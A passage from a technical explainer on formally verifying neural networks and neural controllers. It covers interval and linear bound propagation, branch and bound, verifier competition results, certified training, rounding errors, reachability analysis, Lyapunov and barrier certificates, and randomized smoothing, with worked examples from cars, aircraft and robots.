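*Interval bounds* require the least computation. The verifier computes the range of each neuron from the ranges of its inputs, layer by layer. Here $x$ and $-x$ both lie between −1 and 1, so each neuron's output lies between 0 and 1, and their sum is at most 2. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the property, because it allows both neurons to output 1 together, which would require $x$ to be 1 and −1 at once. In a deep network, such errors accumulate from layer to layer.

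*Linear bound propagation*, the method behind the CROWN family of verifiers, keeps track of how each neuron depends on the input. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) explain it in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*. For an unstable neuron whose $z$ lies between $\ell<0$ and $u>0$, the verifier replaces the bent ReLU function with two straight lines that enclose it:

$$\alpha z\ \le\ \text{ReLU}(z)\ \le\ \frac{u(z-\ell)}{u-\ell},\qquad 0\le\alpha\le1$$

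In the example, $\ell=-1$ and $u=1$ for both neurons, so the upper lines are $(x+1)/2$ and $(-x+1)/2$. Adding them gives

$$y\le\frac{x+1}{2}+\frac{-x+1}{2}=1$$

The two $x$ terms cancel, and the bound is exact. For a larger network, the verifier starts at the output and works back through the layers, using the upper or lower line for each neuron according to the sign of its weight in the formula so far. This produces one linear bound in terms of the inputs and takes about as much computation as calculating a gradient.

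Any lower slope $\alpha$ from 0 to 1 is valid, but some give tighter bounds. Using the same slope for both neurons in the example proves that $y\ge0$. A slope of 1 for the first and 0 for the second proves only that $y\ge x$, which allows $y$ to be as low as −1. Modern verifiers therefore adjust the slopes with gradient methods to tighten the bound.

Even with the best slopes, linear bounds may be too loose to prove a true property. For example, on the same range, $y=\text{ReLU}(x)-\text{ReLU}(x-0.5)$ rises from 0 to 0.5 and then stays there. Interval bounds give $y\le1$, and linear bounds with the best slope, $\alpha=0.5$, give $y\le0.75$, so neither can prove that $y\le0.6$.

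*Branch and bound* deals with this by dividing the problem into parts and calculating a bound for each. If the verifier splits the first example at $x=0$, one neuron is off in each half and the other outputs at most 1. Even plain intervals then prove that $y\le1$. In the second example, both neurons are off when $x$ is negative. When $x$ is positive, the first neuron is always on, and a slope of 1 for the second gives

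$$y\le x-(x-0.5)=0.5$$

The verifier keeps splitting the parts it has not yet proved until none are left, it finds a counterexample, or time runs out.

The number of parts grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Cutting each of five inputs into ten ranges makes 100,000 boxes, which a graphics processor can check in large batches. Cutting each of the 3,072 values in a small colour image once would make $2^{3072}$ boxes. For networks with this many inputs, verifiers usually split on whether an unstable neuron is on or off, and they try to choose the neurons that matter most. When splitting inputs, Li, Zhong and colleagues usually cut the one with the largest $|a_i|(u_i-\ell_i)$, where $a_i$ is that input's weight in the linear bound and $u_i-\ell_i$ is the width of its range.

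Exact solvers represent every neuron without approximation. One approach gives each unstable neuron a variable $s$ that must be 0 or 1, and describes the neuron's output $r$ by four limits:

$$r\ge0,\qquad r\ge z,\qquad r\le us,\qquad r\le z-\ell(1-s)$$

These limits force $r=z$ if $s$ is 1 and $r=0$ if $s$ is 0. A general-purpose optimiser can then search over the values of $s$. If $s$ could take any value between 0 and 1, the limits would allow everything up to the upper line used in linear bound propagation. The exact version is tighter because it allows only 0 and 1, but the search may take exponentially long.

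These methods work best together. The verifier α,β-CROWN first runs an attack, since a counterexample would disprove the property. If the attack fails, it calculates linear bounds once for the whole region, and starts splitting only if those bounds are inconclusive. For some smaller networks, it also uses an exact optimiser.

### The collision-avoidance networks

The networks that became the standard test for verifiers came from a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The prototype has 45 small networks, each with 300 ReLU neurons in six layers and about 13,000 parameters. Each network receives five numbers describing the positions and movements of two aircraft and scores five options, such as turning left. The system recommends the option with the lowest score.

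The researchers wrote ten properties. One requires the network not to advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching. Four properties apply to all 45 networks and six apply to one network each, which makes 186 problems.

Reluplex, Katz and colleagues' solver, could handle networks about ten times as large as earlier methods could. It first solves the linear part of the problem without enforcing the ReLU conditions. It then repairs the conditions that the solution breaks, and considers a neuron's on and off cases separately only when repairs are not enough. *DeepSafe* (2017), which used Reluplex to check networks for robustness, explains that this often lets the solver ignore many of the neurons. Even so, some of the original problems took days and others never finished.

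Three tools in the 2026 contest solved all 186 problems within the limit of 116 seconds per problem, proving the property in 139 cases and finding counterexamples in 47. One of them, PyRAT, took less than three seconds on each of the first 45. Part of the gain in speed comes from faster computers, but better bounds and branching also contribute.

Each property concerns the advice at one moment and not the flight that follows, so a counterexample doesn't mean that two aircraft would collide, and the 139 proofs don't establish that the aircraft stay apart. The proofs do give certainty about every combination of the five inputs in the stated ranges, which no amount of simulation could give.

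### What verifiers can handle now

The annual verification contest gives the best view of the field's progress. Kaulen and colleagues report that seven tools competed in 2025 and that α,β-CROWN won. The contest had 16 regular sets of problems, which at least half the teams had voted to include, and nine extended sets. One wrong answer cancelled the points from 15 correct ones.

It won again in 2026, against 12 other tools and on 24 regular and six extended sets. Of the 3,373 regular problems, it solved 3,164, or 94%. Its results on six of the sets show how little the size of a network alone reveals about the difficulty:

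| Networks | Parameters | Input values | Problems | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Two-level lattice (artificial) | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | 32 | 20 | 12 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic-sign readers | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 2,700 to 12,288 | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
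| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The lattice networks can be enormous, but they have only two inputs and most of their weights are zero. The best-performing verifier of 2026 left more than a third of the vision transformer problems unsolved, even though those networks are tiny. The transformers have thousands of inputs and use operations that are harder to enclose between straight lines than a ReLU.

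The VGG16 result is the largest in the table, but it covers only 18 problems, some of which let the attacker change only one pixel. In another set, on recognising objects indoors as the camera moves, α,β-CROWN solved 99 of 100 problems, but the camera moves only about a hundredth of a millimetre or turns a fraction of a thousandth of a degree. A high success rate on such problems is weak evidence that a verifier could handle the movements of a real vehicle.

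These percentages also don't measure how robust the networks are, because the people who propose problems often choose hard ones. For the CIFAR-100 set, they removed the images that simple linear bounds could handle.

The traffic-sign results are more relevant to cars. The most accurate of the three networks read about 96% of German signs correctly. The problems allowed pixel changes of five sizes, and even for the smallest changes, no tool proved that any of the networks was robust on a single image. In most cases, α,β-CROWN found a change that altered the network's answer. These networks restrict their weights to −1 and 1 to save computing power, so the result may not carry over to other designs.

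Verifiers did better on a simplified object detector, proving in 66 of 72 cases that it would still find the object. The designers had replaced most of the original detector with a much smaller network, trained it on attacks, and reduced its input images to 52 by 52 pixels.

Manufacturers keep the networks in their production vehicles secret, so outsiders cannot compare them directly with these networks, but input size gives a rough idea of the gap. VGG16 takes 150,528 numbers, while one colour image of 1920 by 1080 pixels contains about 6.2 million, and a car may have several cameras. The contest did include one network with 1.2 million inputs. Several tools solved all six of its problems, but by finding counterexamples, which is usually much easier than proving that there are none.

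### Whether the verifiers themselves are right

The designers of some 2026 problems made the counterexamples hard to find. A baseline tool that ran a standard attack and then calculated linear bounds found none of them, while α,β-CROWN found 45. The difference shows how many counterexamples a search can miss. But α,β-CROWN also gave one wrong answer on these problems, its only one in the regular contest.

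A false claim that a network is safe can easily go unnoticed. The judges usually don't know the right answer, so they penalise such a claim only when another tool produces a valid counterexample. On the vision transformer set, a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 problems, 77 more than α,β-CROWN, and received full marks. ACT had given ten wrong answers on other problem sets. Its 200 proofs may all be correct, but this set was a poor check on them because its designers had removed the images on which an attack had succeeded.

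The developers of the second-placed tool, Vibecheck, produced it in two months, largely by having an AI coding program write it. It solved 3,108 of the regular problems and received no penalties. An engineer certifying a braking system would still need better grounds for trusting the code than a clean record in a contest. One solution is for the verifier to output a proof that a much simpler program can check, which Ladner and colleagues want contests to require eventually. Tobler and colleagues instead proved the code of their own certifier correct.

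### Training a network to be verifiable

Developers can also make verification easier by changing the network. In *certified training*, the training program calculates bounds on the network's output for a whole region around each example and penalises the network when those bounds are poor. One method used for the 2026 contest combines two losses:

$$(1-w)\,\ell_{\text{attack}}+w\,\ell_{\text{interval}}$$

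Here $\ell_{\text{attack}}$ is the loss on an altered image found by an attack, $\ell_{\text{interval}}$ is the highest loss that interval bounds allow, and $w$ sets the balance between them. The attack finds only some of the harmful changes, so its loss may be lower than the true worst-case loss, while the interval loss covers every allowed change but may be much higher.

The cost is accuracy. The following results are for networks that sort small photographs into ten classes, from a collection called CIFAR-10. The allowed change is in brightness steps, and the verifier had 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 images:

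| Allowed change per pixel | Network | Correct on unaltered images | Proved correct for every allowed change | No answer in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 steps | Standard width | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| 2 steps | Wider | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| 8 steps | Standard width | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| 8 steps | Wider | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |

Training the standard network to withstand 8 steps instead of 2 lowered its accuracy on unaltered images by 26 percentage points. Good classifiers trained in the ordinary way get well over 90% of these images right. The comparison doesn't include an ordinarily trained network of the same design, so it doesn't show the full loss of accuracy from certified training, but the loss is clearly large. A car that misread two in five ordinary scenes would be unusable, even with proofs about how it handled the rest.

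Some of the loss is probably unavoidable, because a network that ignores small changes may also ignore useful detail. Some comes from loose bounds. In the hand example, the output never exceeds 1, but training with intervals would penalise the network as though it could reach 2. The network can reduce that penalty by using smaller weights, but it then responds less to everything.

Verification time also limits what developers can learn from the results. The wider network has fewer proved images at 2 steps, but many of its cases were unresolved. If all of those were safe, its share would be 74.6%, compared with at most 72.6% for the standard network. The wider network could therefore be more robust, but developers would need more computation to find out.

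### Proofs about real numbers

Most of these proofs ignore the rounding in a deployed network, and the verifier's own arithmetic is rounded too.

A verifier that rounds an upper bound down may report a slightly stronger guarantee than it has proved. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) presents efficient ways to use such rounding errors to find inputs that contradict the results of two verifiers. A verifier can prevent this by always rounding upper bounds up and lower bounds down, but this makes it somewhat slower and its bounds somewhat looser. PyRAT's developers say that their tool accounts for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor, but they do not say the same for the graphics processors that speed up large problems.

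Careful rounding in the verifier does nothing about rounding in the deployed network, which is why Szász and colleagues argue that existing verifiers aim at the wrong target. A safety margin can close the gap if the rounding error is known. Let $\hat F(x)$ be the value that the deployed computer produces, and suppose it never differs from $F(x)$ by more than $\eta$. Then

$$F(x)>\eta\quad\text{for all }x\in X\qquad\Longrightarrow\qquad \hat F(x)>0\quad\text{for all }x\in X$$

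If the verifier proves that $F(x)$ is at least 0.02 and $\eta$ is 0.001, the property also holds on the computer. It is hard to find an $\eta$ that covers every input and every order in which the hardware might add the numbers. In an ordinary network $\eta$ may be tiny, but an attacker who can tamper with the weights can make it large, as Szász and colleagues did in their misleading networks.

To allow for rounding, the contest's judges used to accept counterexamples that broke the limits by a small amount, so one tool could prove a property while another reported a violation, and both could be right under the rules. In 2026, the judges required the input to obey its limits exactly. If the output missed the required value by no more than 0.0001, the tool still earned its points, but the judges did not count the counterexample as evidence against another tool's proof.

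A carmaker has to settle such borderline cases for the hardware in the car. Moving the network to a new chip, or storing its weights with fewer digits to save memory, could change $\eta$, so the carmaker would have to check the margin again.

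## Proving safety of a network that controls a physical system

A proof about a network's output at one moment does not make the system it controls safe, because each output changes the state that becomes the next input. Suppose a network keeps a car in its lane, and an engineer has proved that it always steers towards the centre. Let $x_t$ be the car's distance to the right of the centre at step $t$, and suppose each correction moves the car back by 2.1 times that distance. Then

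$$x_{t+1}=x_t-2.1\,x_t=-1.1\,x_t$$

A car that starts 1 metre right of centre is 1.1 metres left of it after one step, 1.21 metres right after two, and more than 2 metres off centre after eight. The car leaves its lane even though every output has the property the engineer proved.

A proof of safety has to cover the closed loop. Reachability analysis computes a set that contains every state the system can reach within a fixed time. Another method uses a certificate function, which assigns a number to each state, and proves that this number can never cross a limit.

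### Enclosing every possible state

The *reachable set* contains all the states a system can get into from a given set of starting states. Nobody can usually calculate it exactly, so a tool calculates an enclosure, a larger set that certainly contains it. If the enclosure includes no unsafe state, the system is safe for the period covered. For a network that acts at fixed intervals, the calculation goes as follows:

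1. Enclose the starting states, for example in a box that gives a range for each position and speed.
2. Bound the network's output over the whole enclosure, using the bound propagation that verifies networks in isolation.
3. Move the enclosure through the equations of motion until the network acts again, allowing for every output within the bounds and every disturbance in $D$.
4. Check all the states passed through on the way, then return to step 2 with the new enclosure.

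Each round can add to the over-estimate. Consider a better lane-keeping network, which moves the car back by half its distance from the centre:

$$x_{t+1}=x_t+u_t,\qquad u_t=-0.5\,x_t$$

If the car starts within 1 metre of the centre, the range of its possible positions halves at every step. A tool that records only the range of each quantity starts with $x_t$ between −1 and 1 and $u_t$ between −0.5 and 0.5, so it computes that their sum lies between −1.5 and 1.5. This range includes an impossible case, in which the car is 1 metre to the right and the network steers it further right. After ten steps, the car is within a millimetre of the centre, but the enclosure extends 58 metres to each side.

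A tool can avoid this error by recording how $u_t$ depends on $x_t$. In *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics*, Shen and Chou (2026) keep such linear relations through both the network and the equations of motion. They note that earlier tools typically reduced the relations to plain ranges when passing results between the two.

The shape of the enclosure can also cause over-estimates, a problem called the *wrapping effect*. If a square of states turns by 45 degrees, the smallest upright box around it is 1.41 times as wide as the square. Eight such turns bring the square back to where it started, but a tool that draws a new box after every turn ends with a box 16 times as wide as the original square.

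Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025), in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, measured how fast this kind of error can grow. They used their own method and a popular tool called NNV to calculate the states from which a simulated rover could hit an obstacle. NNV's set was 1.9 times as large as theirs when they looked 0.5 seconds ahead, and 3.2 times as large at 2.5 seconds. Their method lays a grid over the states and calculates, for each point, how close the system could come to failure under the worst disturbances. It is more precise, but the number of points grows exponentially with the number of variables, as it does for a grid of test cases.

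Splitting the starting set into smaller parts and following each one separately usually tightens an enclosure. In one of Shen and Chou's tests, eight parts reduced its volume by 70%. Splitting helps less over long periods. When they ran a simulated four-rotor drone for up to five times the original length, 42% of the enclosures became infinitely large. Splitting reduced that share to 24%.

A tool can also start from the unsafe states and work backwards to every state that could lead to them. If none of these is a starting state, the system is safe. Working backwards is harder than working forwards because a ReLU neuron that outputs 0 may have received any negative number, so its output does not determine its input. Akinwande, Katz and colleagues combine forward and backward analysis in *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) and report better results than earlier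 methods.

### A braking car ahead

*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes an annual competition for tools that verify closed-loop systems containing neural networks. Four tools attempted 12 problems in 2026. The problems and nearly all the verdicts were the same as in 2025, but one tool had become much faster.

One problem concerns adaptive cruise control. Each car has a position $x$, a speed $v$ and an acceleration $a$, which change according to

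$$\dot x=v,\qquad \dot v=a,\qquad \dot a=-2a+2c-0.0001\,v^2$$

A dot marks a rate of change, $c$ is the acceleration the controller commands, and the last term is air drag. The car takes a moment to respond because $a$ moves gradually towards $c$. The rear car's network has five layers of 20 neurons. Every 0.1 seconds it receives the set speed, the desired time gap, the rear car's speed, the distance to the front car and the difference between the two cars' speeds, and it outputs $c$.

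The front car starts 79 to 100 metres ahead, at 32 to 32.2 m/s, while the rear car travels at 30 to 30.2 m/s. The front car then brakes, with $c$ fixed at −2 m/s². For the next five seconds, the rear car must keep a distance of at least

$$10+1.4\,v_{\text{rear}}$$

which is 52 metres at 30 m/s. The tool CORA proved this in 3.2 seconds, following its enclosure through 50 decisions by the network. Before attempting a proof, CORA simulates random runs to look for a violation. If it finds one, it also encloses that run, because an ordinary simulation contains numerical errors and is not proof by itself.

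The proof covers infinitely many starting states, but the problem is easy. From the smallest starting gap, a rear car that held its speed at 30.2 m/s would still be about 67 metres behind after five seconds. The proof therefore mainly shows that the network does not accelerate when it should not. It also does not cover what happens after those five seconds. By then the front car would be about 7 m/s slower than a rear car that had held its speed, and if the rear car continued at that speed, it would break the requirement less than two seconds later.

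The proof also assumes that the front car brakes at a fixed, gentle rate of 2 m/s², compared with 8 m/s² in the earlier safe-distance example. It doesn't cover a driver who brakes harder, or who alternates between braking and accelerating to confuse the network.

### Problems the tools could not settle

The tools differed much more on other problems. Times are for completed proofs, and a dash means that Sasaki and colleagues list no result:

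| Problem | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach | immrax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 3.2 s | 2.9 s | 0.5 s | 0.1 s |
| Navigation, standard controller | 412 s | 135 s | Not proved | – |
| Navigation, controller trained for robustness | 2.3 s | 22 s | 7.6 s | 33 s |
| Quadrotor | 33 s | 3,466 s | Undecided | – |
| Double pendulum, "less robust" controller | Undecided | 67 s | 825 s | – |
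| Spacecraft docking | Undecided | – | Undecided | – |

In the docking problem, one spacecraft approaches another and must obey a speed limit that falls as it gets closer:

$$\text{speed}\le 0.2+0.002054\times\text{distance}$$

with speed in metres per second and distance in metres. Simulated runs looked stable, but CORA's enclosure exploded over the 40 seconds and the tool gave no verdict. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the curved shape of this requirement. The starting states also leave almost no room for error. At the nearest point, the fastest allowed start is 0.396 m/s and the limit is 0.403 m/s, so an over-estimate of 2% is enough to prevent a proof. When JuliaReach's developers halved the range of starting speeds, their tool proved the requirement in seven seconds.

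In the navigation problem, a different training method mainly made a controller's safety much easier to prove. A small robot has to pass an obstacle and be in a goal area six seconds later. Both controllers have two hidden layers of 64 neurons and are safe under the stated conditions. Developers trained one in the usual way, on individual states. For the other, each training step took account of a whole set of states around the current one. CORA needed 412 seconds and repeated splitting for the standard controller, but only 2.3 seconds for the set-trained one. CROWN-Reach divided the starting set into 640 parts for the standard controller and 25 for the set-trained one.

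Tools can sometimes complete a proof by covering fewer starting states, but this can make the proof much weaker. JuliaReach completed the quadrotor proof only after its developers cut each of the six starting ranges to a hundredth of its width. In another problem, a controller balances a pole on a cart and acts every 0.02 seconds for ten seconds. CORA proved a version with each of the four starting ranges cut to 40% of its width, which left less than 3% of the original set by volume. Sasaki and colleagues suspect that the frequent decisions cause the difficulty, since each one can widen the enclosure.

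These networks are also very small, with at most a thousand neurons, five hidden layers and 12 inputs. By contrast, the tools for isolated networks have handled some networks with millions of parameters.

### Certificates without a time limit

A reachability proof stops at its time limit, but a certificate function can cover unlimited time. A *Lyapunov function* proves that a system settles at a target state. Let $g(x)$ be the next state after $x$, with the controller included, and let $x^*$ be the target. The function $V$ must satisfy

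$$V(x^*)=0,\qquad V(x)>0\ \text{ and }\ V(g(x))<V(x)\ \text{ for every other } x$$

$V$ works like a measure of energy that falls at every step. For the lane-keeping network that halves the car's distance from the centre at each step, $V(x)=x^2$ meets this condition because it falls to a quarter of its value each time. This proves that the car converges on the centre, even though the range-only enclosure for the same car reached 58 metres. For the network that overcorrects, $V$ rises by 21% at every step, so the condition fails.

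A verifier can check these conditions over a region by branch and bound. The proof holds only for starting states from which the car cannot leave that region. Engineers usually find such states by choosing a value $c$ such that every state with $V(x)\le c$ lies inside the region. If $V$ starts below $c$, it never rises above $c$, so the car stays in the region.

The inequality is hard to check very close to the target, where both sides approach zero. In an example by Li, Zhong and colleagues, the condition becomes

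$$V(g(x))<0.9\,V(x)+0.000001$$

which makes $V$ shrink until it is no more than about 0.00001. With $V=x^2$ and distances in metres, the car comes within about 3 millimetres of the centre.

Many safety properties do not require a system to settle anywhere, only to stay out of danger. A *barrier certificate* proves this. Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025), in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, state three conditions for a function $B$:

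$$\begin{aligned}
&B(x)\ge0 &&\text{for every starting state}\\
&B(x)<0 &&\text{for every unsafe state}\\
&\nabla B(x)\cdot F(x)+\alpha(B(x))\ge0 &&\text{wherever } B(x)\ge0
\end{aligned}$$

$F(x)$ is the rate at which the state changes under the controller, so $\nabla B(x)\cdot F(x)$ is the rate at which $B$ changes. The function $\alpha$ is increasing and $\alpha(0)=0$, so $B$ may fall while it is large, but it must fall more slowly as it approaches zero and cannot fall at all at zero.

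Suppose a car approaches a wall and must stay at least 5 metres away. When the car is $x$ metres from the wall, its controller sets the speed to $0.5(x-5)$ m/s. The function $B(x)=x-5$ is negative exactly where the car is unsafe, and it changes at the rate $-0.5(x-5)=-0.5B$. With $\alpha(B)=0.5B$, the two terms in the third condition sum to zero, so the condition holds. The car slows as it gets nearer and never comes within 5 metres of the wall.

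None of the three conditions depends on time. To become unsafe, the system would have to reach a state where $B=0$ and then move to one where $B<0$, which the third condition rules out. The set of states with $B(x)\ge0$ is therefore *forward invariant*, meaning that a system that starts inside it stays there. The safe-distance rule in RSS relies on the same principle.

Researchers usually can't write down a suitable $B$ or $V$ by hand for a complicated controller, so they often train a second network to serve as the certificate. Henzinger and colleagues describe the usual loop. A learning program proposes a controller and a certificate, and a verifier searches for a state that breaks one of the conditions, such as a car 1.3 metres off centre for which $V$ rises instead of falling. If it finds one, the learning program adds that state to its training data and tries again. The loop ends when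 the verifier proves all the conditions or time runs out.

If the search for a certificate runs out of time, the controller may still be safe, because a valid certificate might exist that the learning program has not found. The computation required also rises steeply with the number of variables. A simple check on a grid with 100 points per variable would need $10^{24}$ points for the quadrotor's 12 variables. Henzinger and colleagues propose using the certificate as a run-time monitor, checking it while the system runs and only for states the system could reach in the next few moments.

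### Camera images and uncertain positions

The competition's controllers receive exact positions and speeds. A controller that works from a camera is harder to verify, because the verification tool must also enclose every image the camera could produce from the enclosed states. Estornell and colleagues make this possible for simple scenes by calculating image bounds for scenes with moving parts. They applied these bounds to networks that controlled three simulated machines (a pole on a cart, a single pendulum and a two-link arm) from colour images of up to 100 by 100 pixels.

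Their enclosures stayed useful for several time steps. For the pole and the arm, earlier methods could not produce such a guaranteed enclosure for even one step. The enclosures then loosened, most of all for the angle of the second link. They also tended to be looser for larger images, although part of the difference may be because the researchers had to train a new controller for each image size. Bounding what the camera could see took up to 26 seconds per step for the arm, even though the image was a clean drawing of two links. The method also needs the exact equations of motion.

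Another approach, like a perception contract, limits the error in the estimated position and leaves the images out of the analysis. Lin and colleagues did this for an aircraft that taxis at 5 m/s and must stay within 10 metres of the runway's centre line. A network estimates the aircraft's position and heading from a wing camera, and a simple formula turns those estimates into steering commands. The researchers measured the network's errors on test images from a flight simulator. They then chose limits that covered a given share of those errors and calculated how the worst errors within the limits could affect the aircraft over 20 seconds.

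The aircraft was safe from its starting position when the limits covered up to 99.68% of the observed errors. At 99.7%, it could leave the runway, but the researchers found other settings for the steering formula that kept it safe. If the camera took ten pictures a second, an error outside the 99.68% limits would occur about every 30 seconds on average. One bad estimate would hardly move the aircraft, but several in a row might move it significantly, and the proof does not cover that case. Real runways could also produce larger errors than the simulator did.

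A second experiment, on a rover crossing dark ground, compared this kind of worst-case calculation with random testing. The rover's position error could grow by 0.1 metres a second while its headlights were off. Lin and colleagues simulated 10,000 runs with random errors for each starting state on a grid. The results settled within the first tenth of the runs, so a tester might have stopped there. But many states that passed were unsafe, and for several of them the worst-case calculation found errors that led to a collision.

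### Other agents who react

The simplest way to include other people in a proof is to treat everything they might do as a disturbance, which avoids having to predict their reactions. The engineer still has to choose limits for the disturbance, as with any set of allowed inputs.

One of the competition's problems shows how much this choice matters. It extends the checks on collision-avoidance advice from a single moment to ten seconds of flight. An aircraft is descending towards another that is 129 to 133 feet below it, and the two must stay more than 100 feet apart vertically. Each second, a network advises the pilot to climb, descend or do neither, and for most advice the pilot can choose how strongly to respond. Some tools cannot analyse every possible response efficiently, so the organisers allowed entrants to assume either that the pilot always responds in the middle of the permitted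 range or that the pilot always chooses the response that brings the aircraft closest together.

| Initial descent, in feet per second | Middle response | Response that brings the aircraft closest |
|---|---|---|
| 19.5 | Safe | Safe |
| 22.5 | Safe | Unsafe |
| 25.5 | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| 28.5 | Unsafe | Unsafe |

At 22.5 feet per second, whether the network is safe depends on the pilot. The failures at higher speeds do not show that the advice was bad. At 25.5 feet per second and from the nearest starting point, even the strongest climb the problem allows, begun immediately, would leave the aircraft only about 99.5 feet apart.

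The proof for the closest response also does not cover every pilot. Moving closer now could lead the network to give stronger advice a second later, so a different series of responses might do more harm. Proving safety for every pilot would require following every possible series of responses.

If other agents react by a known rule, a tool can include that rule in its equations. Shen and Chou did this for six simulated quadrotors, with 72 state variables in total, that flew in different directions while a spring-like force drew each one towards the centre of the group. Over 100 steps, the position ranges in the enclosure were on average 1.37 times as wide as those covered by 100,000 sampled runs, and the calculation took about 0.2 seconds. This is impressive for so many variables, but the quadrotors all followed a fixed rule, unlike human drivers, and none was trying to make another crash.

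### The model and the real vehicle

All these proofs are about equations. The cruise control model, for example, leaves out hills, curves, ice, worn brakes and sensor errors.

Even a small difference in the model can change whether a controller is found to be safe. In the competition's single pendulum problem, the controller acts every 0.05 seconds and must bring the pendulum within a certain range of angles in half a second. Three tools proved that it does. The fourth, immrax, can only represent a controller that acts continuously, and under that assumption it found a starting state from which the pendulum arrives too late. Both results are valid because the tools analysed different systems, so an engineer would have to know which system matches the hardware.

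The usual way to allow for model error is to add a disturbance $w$ to the equations and prove safety for every $w$ up to some limit $W$. For a car whose acceleration may differ from the model by up to $W$, the position may differ after $t$ seconds by as much as

$$\tfrac12\,W\,t^2$$

if nothing corrects it. An error of 0.5 m/s² adds up to 6.25 metres in five seconds and 25 metres in ten. The controller will correct some of this as it observes the actual distance, but a larger $W$ still widens the enclosure and makes a proof harder to complete. One competition problem, a simple model of a car, includes such an error, but limits it to 0.0001 in the model's units of acceleration.

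Someone also has to show that the real error stays below $W$. Test drives can measure this error only in the conditions they include. This is harder when the equations of motion are themselves a trained network. Shen and Chou state that the guarantees of their planning method apply to the learned model, and suggest estimating its error from data, which would make the guarantee statistical. Their method also worked on a real robot that pushed a T-shaped block. This is good evidence that the learned model was accurate enough for that task, but it does not bound the model's error.

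Physics makes safety easier to prove for vehicles because it limits what can happen. Tyre grip, for example, limits how hard a car can brake, and engineers agree on the form of the equations even when they disagree about the values in them. A market has no comparable equations. Its next price depends on the decisions of other traders, who may change their programs after seeing how a newcomer trades. None of the competition's 12 problems concerns a market.

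Suppose an engineer assumed that a $100 share could move by at most 10 cents a minute. After the 390 minutes of a US trading day, the calculated range of possible prices would run from $61 to $139. A tighter limit would give a narrower range, but a single news story could move the price faster than that limit allows. The range keeps widening because the trading program has no reliable way to bring the price back, whereas a car's controller can restore a safe distance by braking.

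## Guarantees that hold with high probability

Exact verification is too slow for many large networks. Statistical methods can handle much larger ones because they only run the network and don't analyse its neurons, but there is a small chance that the guarantee is wrong, or that it fails in the next case.

### A vote among noisy copies

In randomized smoothing, a program runs a classifier $f$ on many noisy copies of an image and returns the most common answer. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved how far an attacker would have to move the image to change that answer:

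$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise added to each value in the image. On a noisy copy, $f$ gives the most common answer with probability $p_A$ and the runner-up with probability $p_B$. $\Phi^{-1}$ is again the inverse of the normal distribution function. The vote gives the same answer for every image less than $R$ away from the original.

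Suppose $\sigma=0.25$, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, and $f$ answers "stop sign" on 99% of the noisy copies and "speed limit" on the other 1%. Since $\Phi^{-1}(0.99)\approx2.326$ and $\Phi^{-1}(0.01)\approx-2.326$,

$$R=0.125\times4.652\approx0.58$$

The proof needs no knowledge of how $f$ works. It considers every classifier that would answer "stop sign" on at least 99% of the copies, and finds the one whose share of correct answers falls fastest as the attacker changes the image. If the attacker's change has size $\|\delta\|$, that classifier still answers "stop sign" with probability

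$$\Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\frac{\|\delta\|}{\sigma}\Big)$$

which reaches one half when $\|\delta\|$ is 0.58. Nobody can prove a larger radius from $p_A$ and $p_B$ alone, because $f$ might be this worst classifier.

The distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Within a distance of 0.58, an attacker can change one value by 148 of the 255 brightness steps, 100 values by about 15 steps each, or all 150,528 values of a 224 by 224 colour image by only 0.4 of a step each. A sticker that changed 10,000 values by 100 steps each would have a distance of about 39, so this certificate would not cover it.

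### The cost in samples and accuracy

The program has to estimate $p_A$ by sampling. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies for each certificate and allowed a 0.1% chance that the certificate was wrong. The program calculates a lower limit for $p_A$ from the samples and uses it in the formula. In the example, the certified radius is about 0.49 if 990 of 1,000 copies agree and about 0.57 if 99,000 of 100,000 agree.

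The radius is limited even when all $n$ copies agree, because the lower limit for $p_A$ is then $0.001^{1/n}$. With $\sigma=0.25$, the largest possible radius is 0.62 for 1,000 copies, 0.95 for 100,000 and 1.21 for 10 million. A developer who wants a much larger radius has to add more noise, which hides details that the classifier needs.

Cohen and colleagues measured this trade-off on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes:

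| Certified distance | Noise, $\sigma$ | Correct on unaltered images | Correct and certified at this distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 67% | 49% |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 37% |
| 2.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 19% |
| 3.0 | 1.00 | 44% | 12% |

These results date from 2019, when no other certified defence worked on images of this size. They already include the benefit of training $f$ on noisy images.

Certifying one photograph took 110 seconds, far too long for a moving car. Classifying it without a certificate took 0.15 seconds with 100 copies, during which a car at 30 m/s travels 4.5 metres. The program gives no answer when the vote is too close, which happened for 12% of photographs with 100 copies and 1% with 10,000. An attacker can cause this by making the vote nearly tied, even with a change slightly smaller than $R$. A car using the method would therefore need a safe way to act when it gets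 no answer.

### Attackers who adapt

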